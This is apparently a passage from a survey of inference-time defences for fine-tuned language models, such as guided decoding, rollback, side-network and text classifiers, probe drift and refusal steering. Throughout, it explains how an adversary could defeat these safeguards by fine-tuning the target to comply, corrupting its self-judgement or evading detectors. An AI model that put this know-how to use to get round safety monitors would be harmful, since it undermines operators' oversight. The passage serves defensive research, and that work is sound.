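The software can also intervene before the answer is complete. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the target's k most probable tokens at each step, add each one to the text so far and have a reward model score the result. The software then picks the token with the highest total:

s(v) = LM(v) + w · r(x, v)

Here LM(v) is the target's score for token v, r(x, v) is the reward for the text x with v added, and w is the weight on the reward.

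Take the two targets from the earlier three-token example, and use their log-probabilities as LM(v). Suppose the reward model gives "Sorry" a reward of 1 and "Sure" a reward of −2, and w is 1.5:

| Target | Score of "Sorry" | Score of "Sure" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −3.00 + 1.5 = −1.50 | −0.36 − 3 = −3.36 | "Sorry" |
| Trained to comply | −5.30 + 1.5 = −3.80 | −0.01 − 3 = −3.01 | "Sure" |

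The rewards are the same for both targets, but the adversary's training outweighs them. Raising w above about 1.76 would bring back the refusal, until the adversary trained the target further. In Khanov and colleagues' tests, however, a large w made the text less coherent, and beyond a certain point even the average reward fell.

Scoring tokens has one advantage over sampling whole answers, because it can find refusals that the target would rarely sample. The target that was trained to comply gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.005, so ten sampled answers would include one that starts with "Sorry" about 5% of the time. With k = 3, the reward model scores "Sorry" every time, because it is still among the target's three most likely tokens. This advantage lasts until fine-tuning pushes every refusal token out of the top k.

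Khanov and colleagues raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model by 19.56%, and got similar improvements on the base version. They used the same reward model to guide the answers and to score them. It matched people's preferences only 74.58% of the time and measured helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the higher reward is weak evidence of safety.

A reward model trained on complete answers may have little to go on after one token. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, instead train a *prefix scorer*, V, to predict the reward that an unfinished answer will get once the base model has completed it. The software can use it at every token:

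P(v) ∝ P_target(v) · exp(λV(v))

Another option is to sample several candidate blocks of, say, 32 tokens, keep the highest-scoring one and continue from there. This improved helpfulness and harmlessness much more than the token version, though less than best-of-n. When the goal was simply longer answers, six candidates per block did about as well as choosing from 50 complete samples.

Without retraining, the scorer also worked on a different PaLM 2 model and on one that the team had fine-tuned with direct preference optimization. This is encouraging for an operator who updates the target often. However, neither change was adversarial, and V predicts what the original model would write next. A scorer may have learned that "I cannot help with that" leads to a safe answer because the original model stops there. If an adversary trains the target to apologise and then comply, that prediction is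 wrong even though the scorer is unchanged.

*DeAL* avoids this problem by having the current target write the continuation. For each candidate token, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, let the target write some way ahead before an evaluator scores the text:

c(yₜ) = log P(y₁ … yₜ) + λ · h(y₁ … yₜ₊ₗ)

where l is the number of tokens of lookahead and h is the evaluator's score. Their evaluators were separate reward models with only 125 million parameters. Human annotators labelled the answers of MPT-7B-instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to the malicious questions in HarmfulQ and to ordinary requests:

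| Method | Harmless answers (HarmfulQ) | Helpful answers (ordinary requests) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 43% | 33% |
| Safety prompt | 63% | 60% |
| Choosing among finished answers | 40% | 53% |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 100% | 23% |
| DeAL, joint reward | 100% | 67% |

Best-of-n, which chooses among finished answers, did not help on HarmfulQ, even with the harmlessness reward. Huang and colleagues observe that well-aligned candidates are harder to find late in generation, and best-of-n selection happens only at the end. Rewarding harmlessness alone made the model less helpful, but a reward model trained on both goals avoided this.

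Huang and colleagues also tested Dolly-v2-3B, a model instruction-tuned without RLHF. DeAL raised its share of harmless answers from 33% to 83%, about the same as the 80% that RLHF achieved. When the prompt ended with the opening words of a compliant answer, 17% of answers were harmless with no defence, 20% with a safety prompt and 73% with DeAL. They say that DeAL also restrained an uncensored version of WizardLM, but they published no figures or examples.

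### When the target is its own judge

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses the target model as its own judge instead of adding a second model. The target writes a short stretch of text and is then prompted to label the response harmful or harmless. "Harmless" scores 1 and "harmful" scores −1, averaged over both orders of the options because models can favour one label. The software then rewinds and tries other continuations, favouring those that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. Each continuation's score also counts towards similar alternatives. After enough rounds, the software keeps the stretch it has tried most often and moves on. On the larger models, this took about four times as long as ordinary generation.

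The team tested RAIN on base LLaMA models, with GPT-4 grading harmlessness. They also tried sampling 500 answers and letting the target choose one:

| Target | Accuracy as its own judge | One answer | Best of 500, self-chosen | RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

Li and colleagues suggest that random sampling can't cover the enormous range of possible answers. The judge's inaccuracy is probably another cause. The 7-billion-parameter models were barely better than chance at judging their own text, so they could hardly have picked out safe answers even if many of the 500 were safe. Accuracy rose with model size, to 98% for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

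An adversary could corrupt this judge through fine-tuning, as with the self-checks in *MetaDefense*. If fine-tuning reversed the target's judgement, RAIN would steer towards harmful text, and a longer search would make the output more harmful.

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, report that methods based on self-reflection work poorly on weakly aligned models. Their alternative mixes probabilities from a small safety-trained guide model into the target model's whenever the two have disagreed enough over recent tokens. But the target still rates the request's risk beforehand, and the guide gets a weight of 0.9 for high-risk requests and 0.1 for the rest. An adversary who trained the target to rate every request as low-risk would leave the guide with almost no influence.

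### Rolling back a harmful answer

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates detecting harm from correcting it. It delays showing the user the most recent tokens while a separate guard model checks the text. In the main tests, it holds back 40 tokens and the guard checks every 20. If the guard finds harm, the software deletes the hidden tokens and rewinds the target model to the point before them.

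In the version that worked best, the software then shows the target its own response and prompts it to write a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The software adds the criticism to the answer, and the target continues from there. The software allows five attempts in all. If they all fail, the target continues anyway, so a harmful answer can still reach the user.

CARE was tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its safety training intact. Without any intervention, 12.28% of the model's answers were harmful. Rewinding and simply sampling again lowered this only to 10.06%. If the five attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each had about a 4% chance of replacing a harmful answer with a harmless one. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a safety-trained model tends to continue a harmful answer once it has started one.

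The self-criticism lowered the rate to 4.53%. Starting the new text with the apology alone gave 6.09%, and asking for criticism without specifying the opening words gave 5.79%. Answer quality, measured as a win rate against GPT-4o, was 55.95%, compared with 58.34% for simple resampling. In another comparison, subtracting an uncensored model's logits at every token cut harmful answers to 6.55% but reduced the win rate to 0.01%. Subtracting them only after a rollback gave 4.57% harmful answers and a 49.63% win rate.

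Hu and colleagues reduced harmful answers more by holding back more tokens than by allowing more retries. When they held back 20 tokens, the harmful rate levelled off at around 4.5% however many attempts they allowed. Holding back more tokens lowered it to about 1% with a single attempt. A longer rewind is more likely to reach a point before the answer turned harmful, where safe continuations are more common.

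These rates probably overstate how well the method works, because the same classifier acted as the guard and graded the answers. Harm that it missed during generation, it would usually miss in the final count too. Altering the target model would leave the guard intact, but the correction would still depend on the target. A model trained to comply with harmful requests might write the apology and then resume the harmful answer.

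### Backtracking as a trained habit

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, train the target model itself to produce a reset token when its answer becomes unsafe and then to write a safe one. The software deletes everything before the token. For a Llama-3-8B model trained this way, 1.5% of answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 5.2% after similar training without backtracking.

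This is a borderline case of inference-time alignment, because the software deletes text during the request, but only if the weights make the reset token probable enough. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the Llama model used the token in 0.2% of its answers to the safety prompts. Preference training raised this to 49.9%. When Zhang and colleagues made the token much less probable at inference, the model produced twice as many unsafe answers. A customer who trains the model to finish harmful answers would also make the reset token less probable, because raising the probability of the next harmful token leaves less for the reset token.

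Later backtracking methods go back only as far as necessary. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) replaces an unsafe passage without discarding the rest of the answer, and *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model specify how far to go back. Both still train the model's weights to make it backtrack.

### Does the target need some safety of its own?

Chawla and colleagues argue that RAIN, DeAL, Nudging and backtracking work only if the target model still has some tendency towards safety, and that training a model for a specialist domain removes that tendency. Their argument is clearly right about backtracking.

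Chawla and colleagues' objection is partly right about RAIN. The target model has to recognise harm, but it doesn't have to be inclined to refuse, and the 30-billion-parameter base model improved a great deal without any safety training. However, their main targets had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and RAIN's self-judging was close to chance at 7 billion, so the objection is reasonable in practice for models of that size.

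The claim seems wrong about DeAL, because a separate reward model supplies the judgement and the method worked on Dolly without RLHF. It is also wrong about Nudging, which takes its safe words from a guide model.

DeAL needs the target model to give some safe continuation enough probability to become a candidate. Base models and specialist models often do, but an adversary can train a model until it hardly ever does. None of the experiments on these search methods reported figures for a target deliberately fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

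### When every candidate is harmful

If the evaluator finds nothing safe, the software can try to change what the target proposes. CARE does this with self-criticism. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, alter the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. They add small random changes, have OpenAI's moderation service score the resulting answers for harm, and move the embeddings in the directions that lowered the score:

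g = average of [ (Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ ] · U

where X is the prompt's embeddings, U is random noise, μ is its size and Φ is the harm score of the answer. On five safety-trained models with between 1 and 20 billion parameters, this removed nearly all the answers that the service had flagged, usually within two steps. The service was both the guide and the grader. The method also needs some of the random changes to produce safer answers. If an altered model complied just as harmfully every time, the differences would be close to zero and the search would have no direction to follow.

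Formal guarantees have the same limit. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each answer a safety budget and subtract a cost whenever a separate function detects harm:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

zₜ is the remaining budget, cₜ is the cost of the next token and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1 and a budget of 3, a cost of 1 followed by a cost of 2 uses up the budget, so the method treats the continuation as infinitely bad. Any way of choosing tokens that keeps the expected cost finite is provably safe with probability one.

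"Safe" in this proof means within the budget, so the guarantee depends on how well the cost function measures harm. The guarantee also gives no protection if every available continuation exhausts the budget, because the expected cost is then infinite whichever one is chosen. In practice, their method, InferenceGuard, searches a limited number of continuations. It gave safe answers 100% of the time on Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training, and 91.04% of the time on Alpaca-7B, which Ji and colleagues describe as unaligned. About one in eleven of Alpaca-7B's answers was therefore unsafe, though nobody had deliberately trained it to be harmful. One version of InferenceGuard also uses a small evaluator that takes the target model's activations as input, so fine-tuning the target could disturb those inputs even if the evaluator's weights stayed the same.

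For an operator who can accept an unhelpful answer, a simpler option is to return a fixed refusal when no candidate passes, which Hu and colleagues suggest as an improvement to CARE. A low p would then lead to more refusals instead of more harmful answers. To get past the evaluator, an adversary would need harmful text that the evaluator misclassifies as safe, and making the target more likely to comply would not be enough.

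## Deciding when to refuse: side networks and external classifiers

The methods described so far steer how the target model answers, so they fail if the model no longer responds to the guidance after fine-tuning. With *routing*, the target doesn't have to produce the refusal. A detector classifies the prompt or the finished answer as harmful or harmless, and the software either passes the text through unchanged or replaces it with a fixed refusal.

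Routing makes premise 4 almost irrelevant, because the user gets a refusal whenever the detector flags a request, even if an adversary has trained the target to comply with everything. The protection then depends on premise 3, that it switches on when the altered model receives a harmful request. The target has no protection against harmful requests that the detector misses, and a false alarm gives the user a refusal instead of an answer.

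Detectors miss many harmful prompts even on the model they were built for. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained *probes*, which are simple linear classifiers applied to a model's activations. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Before the models were changed, the probes caught 37% to 83% of harmful prompts, depending on the model and dataset.

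### How HyperSafe builds a detector for each checkpoint

Fine-tuning changes the activations, so a detector built for one *checkpoint*, or saved version of a model's weights, may not suit the next. HyperSafe, a method from July 2026, generates a new detector for each checkpoint. The detector is a *side network*, a small network that runs next to the fine-tuned model and takes that model's activations as input. Training one from scratch every time would require harmful examples and computing time. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, instead train a *hypernetwork*, a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. They do this once for each original model:

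1. They fine-tune copies of a safety-trained model on 18 ordinary datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and reading comprehension.
2. For each copy, they train a side network to tell harmful prompts from prompts typical of the copy's own task. The harmful ones, about 7,000, come from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with labels for harm.
3. They train the hypernetwork to produce those side networks' weights from the copies' activations, with extra terms in the loss that reward side networks for classifying prompts correctly.

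When a new checkpoint arrives, the operator runs it on 50 prompts typical of its task and averages the activations at the last token, layer by layer:

aₗ = (1/50) Σᵢ hₗ(xᵢ)

Here hₗ(xᵢ) denotes the activations at layer l on prompt xᵢ. Together, the averages roughly summarize how fine-tuning changed the model. The hypernetwork splits each average into a direction and a length and uses these to compute the side network's weights in less than a minute on a single GPU. The operator doesn't need harmful examples or have to train anything.

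The side network has 12 layers and adds 3–4% to the number of parameters. Each layer takes a weighted mix of the target's activations, compressed to a quarter of their width, and the output of the side network's previous layer:

input to layer k = μₖ · W h + (1 − μₖ) · sₖ₋₁

where h is the target's activations at a corresponding layer, W compresses them, sₖ₋₁ is the previous layer's output and μₖ is a weight that the hypernetwork also sets. From the last layer, the side network computes a safety score λ between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). If λ reaches 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the target answers exactly as it would have without HyperSafe.

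Like InferAligner's gate, HyperSafe only partly satisfies premise 1. Fine-tuning the target model can't alter the hypernetwork, but it can change the activations used in the fingerprint and those the side network reads on every request.

### HyperSafe's results

Aliev and colleagues tested HyperSafe on the chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They held out four datasets at a time, in three rounds, which gave them 12 fine-tuned checkpoints of each model from datasets outside the hypernetwork's training. They compared HyperSafe with OneShot, a method that repairs the weights by training on a single safety example. The table gives averages over the 12 checkpoints, in per cent:

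| Model and measure | Original model | Fine-tuned | OneShot | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, task accuracy | 47.7 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 4.0 | 22.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.0 | 22.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, task accuracy | 53.4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 72.8 |
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 3.6 | 19.2 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
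| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 0.6 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.7 | 30.8 | 6.6 | 0.1 |

Average harmful rates fell from 19–31% to almost nothing, and no checkpoint exceeded 0.7% on any benchmark. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on average. OneShot also removed most of the harmful answers, but it badly damaged some of the Llama models. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 18.8% in the one trained on science questions.

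HyperSafe's harmful rates are well below those of the original models, so it does more than restore their behaviour. We would expect a stricter filter to raise more false alarms, but Aliev and colleagues report no over-refusal benchmark, so false alarms show up only as lost accuracy. The largest losses were on two Llama checkpoints. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6% on AG News, a test of sorting news articles by subject, and from 37.8% to 34.4% on Dolly's everyday instructions. If a blocked prompt scores zero and would otherwise have scored about the average, HyperSafe blocked roughly 4% of the news articles and 9% of the Dolly instructions. The Dolly figure is high for a product that ordinary people use, but accuracy fell by only 3.4 points because the model scored so low to begin with.

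Harmless requests that sound alarming would probably be wrongly refused more often, because the side networks learned to separate BeaverTails prompts from material such as multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, which differ from harmful requests in format and subject as well as in harmfulness. The choice of harmless training prompts also affects safety. When Aliev and colleagues left the instruction-following datasets out of the hypernetwork's training, the harmful rate on four Llama checkpoints rose from 0.05% to 4.88%.

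They also tested whether a side network still works after a different kind of fine-tuning. They generated side networks for four Llama checkpoints trained with LoRA, then attached them unchanged to models trained on the same data with all the weights free to change. The average harmful rate of those models fell from 14.6% to 0.1%, and accuracy stayed within 0.3 points. (The starting rates in this test are puzzling. The LoRA model trained on science questions has a harmful rate of 8.6% here and 41.7% on BeaverTails in the main results.)

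This transfer is useful to an operator, but it also raises doubts about how closely the detector needs to match its checkpoint. Removing the task-specific calibration prompts raises the same doubts, because the harmful rate rose only to 0.3% and average accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Tailoring seems to help mostly by reducing false alarms. Aliev and colleagues did not compare HyperSafe with a single side network shared by all checkpoints, which would have measured the benefit of tailoring directly.

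HyperSafe was tested only on models fine-tuned with benign datasets, which taught them to answer questions, solve problems and follow ordinary instructions. The results are therefore good evidence that premise 3 holds when fine-tuning damages safety by accident, but they provide no evidence about whether it holds when someone deliberately trains a model to comply with harmful requests.

### Classifiers that read only text

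A classifier that reads the conversation's text can work with any target, whatever its weights. Llama Guard 4, a language model with 12 billion parameters, reads a prompt or an answer and writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated, from a list of 14 that includes violent crimes, privacy and elections. Meta's documentation, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, explains that filtering prompts stops a harmful request before the target responds, while filtering answers gives the target a chance to respond safely, so the software only has to block unsafe answers. In Meta's own English test of answer filtering, the model caught 69% of unsafe answers and flagged 11% of safe ones.

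Fine-tuning the target can't change this classifier or how it processes a given text, so the classifier satisfies premise 1 completely. It is less clear whether it satisfies premise 3 as well as HyperSafe does. Aliev and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, 6.7% in HEx-PHI and 53.6% in BeaverTails, and compare these figures with HyperSafe's rates of 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.1%.

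The comparison favours HyperSafe, partly because its figures count harmful answers that reached the user, while Llama Guard's appear to count prompts that it failed to flag. A missed prompt leads to a harmful answer only if the target model complies, and none of the 12 unprotected Llama models gave harmful answers to more than 41.7% of the BeaverTails prompts. Adding Llama Guard could not have raised that share to the 53.6% reported for it. If its misses were unrelated to the target's behaviour, it would have left about 12% of answers harmful on BeaverTails (0.536 × the unprotected rate of 22.4%) and 1.5% on AdvBench. HyperSafe would still be ahead, but by much less.

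BeaverTails was also the source of the harmful prompts in HyperSafe's training, although the test prompts were different. Llama Guard follows Meta's own list of hazards, and Meta declines to compare it with competitors because they follow other policies. Some of the misses may therefore be disagreements about what counts as harmful. Aliev and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for either method on the same harmless prompts, so a lower threshold might explain part of HyperSafe's lead.

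Chawla and colleagues made a comparison that does include harmless prompts, using Llama Guard as a baseline for ALIGNBEAM. The target was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the figures are the percentages of requests refused, according to string matching:

| Method | HarmBench | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JailbreakBench (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.0 | 17.5 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
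| Llama Guard on prompts | 98.2 | 99.4 | 85.5 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
| Llama Guard on answers | 98.2 | 99.4 | 83.4 | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| ALIGNBEAM | 79.6 | 94.4 | 61.4 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

Llama Guard blocked nearly all the direct harmful requests, but also more than a third of the harmless ones. Chawla and colleagues attribute these false refusals to surface features, because a harmless question may contain the same drug names, financial terms or code snippets as a harmful one. Filtering answers instead of prompts didn't reduce over-refusal, which is surprising given Meta's reasoning.

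String matching distorts this comparison because it always detects a filter's standard refusal but misses some of ALIGNBEAM's. When Chawla and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the guide, a trained judge rated 99.6% of the AdvBench answers safe, while string matching found refusals in only 7.1%. On HarmBench, Llama Guard leads ALIGNBEAM by about 19 points under string matching but by only 7 under trained classifiers (98.8% safe against 91.6%). String matching probably also misses some of ALIGNBEAM's refusals of harmless requests, so ALIGNBEAM's advantage on over-refusal may be smaller than it looks too.

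On these figures, Llama Guard is the better choice for an operator who mainly wants to stop blunt harmful requests. It is less suitable for a medical or financial assistant, whose ordinary users ask the kind of question that triggers false alarms.

### How a detector goes out of date

A text classifier gives the same result for a prompt before and after the target model changes, but a detector that reads the model's activations may not. The detector can become worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, or it can keep the ranking while all the scores shift relative to the threshold.

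Drift alone can do a lot of damage. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts follow one with mean 3 and the same spread. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33, and an update then moves every score by the same amount:

| Change in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% |
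| +1.3 | 15% | 98% |
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% |

The ranking is identical in all three rows, so a test that measures only ranking would find nothing wrong.

Shire and Kim measured changes of this size in real models by replacing the model underneath each probe while keeping the probe and its threshold fixed. Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the chat version raised the false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. Between two releases of the chat version, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. In both cases, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one changed by less than 0.006.

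They also fine-tuned the base model with LoRA. Training on Alpaca barely changed the false-alarm rate, which averaged at most 1.6 times its target at any layer. Training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, raised it to as much as 21 times the target. A detector of harmful requests therefore seems most likely to drift when the fine-tuning data is also about harmful requests, as it is in an attack.

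The operator can correct the threshold without any new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them, which brought the false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts back to within 2% of its target. The probe may still catch fewer harmful prompts than before. In the Mistral base-to-chat case, the share it caught fell from about 40% to 35%.

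Fine-tuning can also make probes worse at ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for harmfulness, privacy and two other properties on a small Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After LoRA fine-tuning, the ranking score fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. For the harmfulness probes, it fell that much in 36% of cases across all updates, a third of which only compressed the weights and did little damage.

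In most cases the new activations still contained the information, and probes that Duan retrained on them typically recovered 98% of the lost score. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. An operator who skips the repair has no obvious warning that the detector has deteriorated, because it still produces scores as usual.

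### What a detector can still read after harmful fine-tuning

Duan's fine-tuned models had not learned to comply with harmful requests, and neither had those that Shire and Kim trained on Alpaca or safety data. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* covers models that had learned to comply, and reports that such training has "minimal impact" on the model's internal signal of harmfulness. This is the most direct evidence that premise 3 can hold after an attack.

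Whether a detector still works after fine-tuning may depend on which token it reads. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful. A few formatting tokens later, at the end of the whole chat prompt, they cluster by whether the model is about to refuse or comply, so a harmful request that the model accepts looks like a harmless one. A detector that reads the end of the prompt could therefore fail once fine-tuning has removed the refusals, while one that reads the end of the instruction might continue to work.

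The team built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, it reached 75% accuracy on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The result fits Jiang and Pan's finding that a model trained on harmful answers could still label requests as harmful when asked. An adversary who deliberately trained against the signal would be a harder test.

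*Prefix Probing* (2025) points out that detectors of this kind can't tell harmful requests from safe ones any better than the target model can. A small model, or one that fine-tuning has damaged, may not represent the difference well enough for the detector to work.

An operator can avoid both problems by reading the activations of a separate model that nobody has fine-tuned. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector called SIREN on general-purpose models. SIREN selects the most informative activations from every layer and feeds them to a small classifier. The researchers compared it with guard models made from the same underlying models, using F1, a score that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Averaged over seven benchmarks, SIREN scored 86.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77.0 for Llama Guard 3. This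 comparison favours SIREN because its training data came from the same seven benchmarks, but SIREN also did better on a collection of reasoning traces it had not trained on.

A provider of fine-tuning could attach such a detector to the original safety-trained model and run every prompt through that model first. This adds computation, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says much of the appeal of probes is that they reuse activations the target model has already computed. But the original model only has to read the prompt, not generate an answer.

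Neither Llama Guard nor a detector on the original model has access to what the target model learned during fine-tuning. Aliev and colleagues give this as a reason for tailoring a detector to the fine-tuned checkpoint, because fine-tuning may teach a model to answer harmfully when a prompt uses some task-specific syntax. If a customer trained a model to understand requests in a private code, for example, Llama Guard and the original model would process a request in that code as nonsense, but the fine-tuned model's activations might reveal its meaning. This main argument for a tailored detector remains untested, because Aliev and colleagues took their harmful prompts from standard benchmarks, which a text classifier can read just as well.

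An operator could run both a side network and an external classifier, and refuse if either flags the prompt. If each misses 10% of harmful prompts and the misses are independent, only 1% get past both. The misses are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a harmful prompt disguised well enough to get past one detector is more likely than average to get past the other. Running both also increases false alarms. If each flags 5% of harmless prompts, the pair flags up to 10%.

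## Whether an altered model still follows the guidance

The target model still writes the answer under steering and mixing, unlike under a fixed refusal. For the protection to survive, the model's output must still follow the guidance after fine-tuning (premise 4), and an adversary must not be able to shape the fine-tuning to defeat the guidance (premise 5). Most of the evidence is about premise 4, and most of it comes from models that nobody had tried to corrupt.

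### Old refusal directions often still work

Some of the best evidence comes from SPECTRA, the repair method in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. Its developers compared Llama-2-7b-chat with a version that another team had fine-tuned on medical text. They computed a refusal direction for each model in much the same way as InferAligner does. The most effective direction came from layer 14 in the original model and from layer 13 in the medical one. The developers then amplified each direction at each of these layers in the medical model and measured the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent:

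| Direction amplified | Layer | GCG | Altered sampling, no chat template | Altered sampling, chat template | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Original model's | 13 | 4 | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Original model's | 14 | 20 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Medical model's own | 13 | 25 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Medical model's own | 14 | 27 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 1 |

In the altered-sampling attacks, the attacker changes how the software picks tokens and may also leave out the formatting that a chat model expects around a request.

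Amplifying the original model's direction in the fine-tuned medical model cut the GCG attack's success rate from 31% to 4%, while amplifying the medical model's own direction cut it only to 25%. The fine-tuned model therefore still responded to the original direction. But the layer mattered about as much as the direction. Amplifying the original direction at layer 14, where it came from, left the success rate at 20%, so an operator who kept both the original direction and its layer would have lost most of the benefit.

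The original direction also doubled the success of altered sampling with the chat template, from 1.4% to 2.8%, although both rates are low. As a control, the developers amplified the difference between the two directions at layer 13. This matched the 4% against GCG but raised the success of plain requests from zero to 3%. The control isn't clean, because the update multiplies the vector by itself and so still amplifies the original direction, even though that direction is subtracted.

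The SPECTRA developers also investigated why the original direction worked better. In the medical model, layer 13 wrote about a quarter less along either direction than in the original model, and almost all of the loss came from earlier layers. The loss was similar for both directions, so it can't explain the difference. But at the last token of the prompt, amplifying the original direction affected harmful prompts much more than harmless ones, while amplifying the medical model's own direction affected both more equally.

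The finished method restricts the change to the outputs that are most active on harmful prompts. Its developers tested it on five fine-tuned models. TAP, in the table below, is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until a version succeeds:

| Fine-tuned model | GCG | TAP | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 31% → 6% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
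| Llama-2, law | 66% → 43% | 58% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 62% → 47% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, medicine | 36% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 66% → 1% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

SPECTRA worked very well on the Gemma models, apart from a slight rise in TAP's success on the finance version. On the legal and financial versions of Llama-2, GCG still succeeded more than 40% of the time. Premise 4 can therefore hold much better for some benign fine-tunes of a model than for others. False refusals rose by at most 1.3 points, but the developers measured them on everyday Alpaca instructions, few of which would look harmful.

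A recomputed refusal direction shows how the model now separates harmful from harmless requests, but not whether it still responds to the old direction. This distinction helps to reconcile SPECTRA's results with those of Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. They trained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue for ten passes over the data, and recomputed the refusal direction along the way. It drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass and strongly in the deeper layers. A penalty that limited the drift also reduced the loss of safety, so the drift probably causes some of the damage. But an operator can still steer along the old direction, and in the medical Llama this worked better than steering along the new one.

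The response to a refusal vector may not depend on safety training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) transferred refusal directions between base models and their safety-trained versions. A safety-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had only a limited effect in the safety-trained one. This matches the InferAligner results, in which specialist models responded to a guide's vectors but not to their own. A base model has never learned to refuse, so its response to the vector presumably comes from pretraining. Harmful fine-tuning might leave that response largely intact, since a short run only needs to change the model's default behaviour.

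Models whose refusals were being strengthened provide weaker evidence. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers found refusal directions at successive stages of safety training, then added each one to the finished models' activations on harmless prompts. In each of three models, four to six directions still reduced compliance to below 80%, and two or three reduced it to below 10%. By contrast, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that as LoRA safety training went on, the original model's directions gradually stopped matching the updated model, so they recomputed them at intervals. Their training deliberately reshaped those directions, so some drift was to be expected.

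### Writing the vector into the weights

SPECTRA edits the fine-tuned model's weights, so it is not inference-time alignment. But its developers prove that the edit has the same effect as a form of steering. The edit changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

where r is the original model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1, α is the strength, and Π is a projection that keeps the outputs most active on harmful prompts. If the layer used to turn an input x into h = Wx, it now produces

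h′ = Wx + α r (rᵀ Π W x) = h + βr, with β = α rᵀ Π h

The edited layer therefore adds a push of size β along the refusal direction. The size depends on the prompt, so the edit does not need a separate gate.

SPECTRA amplifies the refusal signal that the model already produces, so its effect depends on how much of that signal survives fine-tuning. If α is 0.07 and a harmful prompt gives rᵀΠh a value of 10, the push, β, is their product, 0.7. If fine-tuning lowers the value by a quarter, the push falls to 0.525. If harmful fine-tuning removes the signal, β is zero and SPECTRA does nothing, and if the value becomes negative, SPECTRA pushes the model away from refusal. InferAligner adds a vector of fixed length once its gate opens, so it doesn't need the target model to produce its own refusal signal at the layers it steers.

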